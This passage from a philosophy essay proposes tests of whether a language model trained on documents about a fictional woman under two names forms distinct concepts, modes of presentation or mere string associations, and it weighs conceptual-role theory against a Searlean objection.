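Suppose researchers train a model on documents about an invented woman. Half the documents call her Tessa Wyke, a beekeeper who lives in Lerwick and is allergic to walnuts. The other half call her T. R. Lorne, a crime novelist who won the Osprey Prize. No document uses both names or hints that they belong to one person.

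The researchers then ask about each name in several wordings, with and without spelling mistakes. Some questions require an inference, such as whether Wyke lives in Scotland. They also connect the model to a catering service and have it order a cake for a dinner in Lorne's honour. Finally, they teach it that Tessa Wyke is T. R. Lorne and repeat the tests. Each account of what the model has learned predicts different results:

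| Test | Two modes of presentation | One concept | String associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions about Wyke | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right only when the wording is familiar |
| "Where does Lorne live?", before the identity | No answer | Lerwick | No answer, or a guess |
| Lorne's cake, before the identity | May contain walnuts | No walnuts | May contain walnuts |
| Both tests, after the identity | Lerwick, and no walnuts | No change | The model can repeat the identity, but little else changes |

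In this example, it would be a mistake for the model to have one concept from the start, because nothing in the documents supports it. The researchers should therefore include a second pair of names that belong to two different women. If the model mixes up those names too, it is confusing people in general.

If researchers state in the prompt that Wyke and Lorne are the same person, they avoid the reversal curse. If the model then answers that Lorne lives in Lerwick, it has used a fact it learned under one name to answer a question about the other. If they instead train the model on the identity and its answers don't change, the cause might only be trouble retrieving facts from the weights. They should also test a fact learned under each name, since a link from Wyke to Lorne may not work in reverse.

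The cake request mentions neither Wyke nor an allergy, so it is harder for a sceptic to explain the model's response as only replacing "Lorne" with "Wyke" and completing a familiar sentence. Researchers could also adapt the case of Kripke's Peter by using one name, "Anton Brell", for a surgeon in some documents and for a folk singer in others, so that any reader would assume there were two men. A model with only string associations should mix up the facts, while a model with two modes of presentation should keep them apart until it learns that the surgeon is the singer, and then combine them.

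The researchers could also examine the model's internals with Yona and colleagues' method, by suppressing the neuron for Wyke before the model learns the identity. If the model has two modes of presentation, this should remove only the facts about beekeeping and Lerwick. If it has one concept, this should also remove the facts about the novels and the prize.

Whether a model can track the aspects under which other people think of things is a separate question. Suppose Sam has read all of Lorne's novels and has heard about Wyke's walnut allergy, but doesn't know that Wyke is Lorne. If asked whether Sam might serve Lorne walnut cake, a model that tracks Sam's beliefs should answer that he might, even though the model has the information that Lorne and Wyke are the same person.

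### What a positive result would mean

If the model passed these tests as the first account predicts, a conceptual-role theorist would say that it had two concepts of one woman, because it drew different conclusions and took different actions under the two names until it learned that they referred to the same person. On this view, a difference in aspect is that kind of difference. The concepts in this example are not about anyone real, but if the example used a real, obscure person, the history of the names could supply the reference.

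A follower of Searle would reply that the model's states have aspectual shape only if they could cause conscious thoughts. Otherwise, on this view, the model merely behaves as if they had it, like the zombie that looks for water.

The Searlean could add that a shop with two database records for one customer may send her two catalogues until a clerk merges the records, but nobody would say that the database had thought of her in two ways. The conceptual-role theorist can answer that the database does almost nothing with its records. It can't infer from an address in Lerwick that the customer lives in Scotland, or from an allergy that she shouldn't have a certain cake. That answer is reasonable, but it makes having a concept a matter of degree, and the theorist has to say roughly how much inference is enough.

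The Searlean position also has a weakness. Ordering different cakes for Wyke and Lorne is much like reaching for the glass labelled "water" and pushing away the one labelled "H2O". Searle can count the man's choice of glass as evidence of an aspect only because he already takes the man to be conscious. But if an unconscious system could pass the test, its workings would already explain why it treats one thing differently under two names, and the example of water and H2O would no longer support Searle's argument so well. He would have to rely instead on questions of interpretation that those workings don't settle, such as whether the model is thinking of a woman or of her undetached parts.
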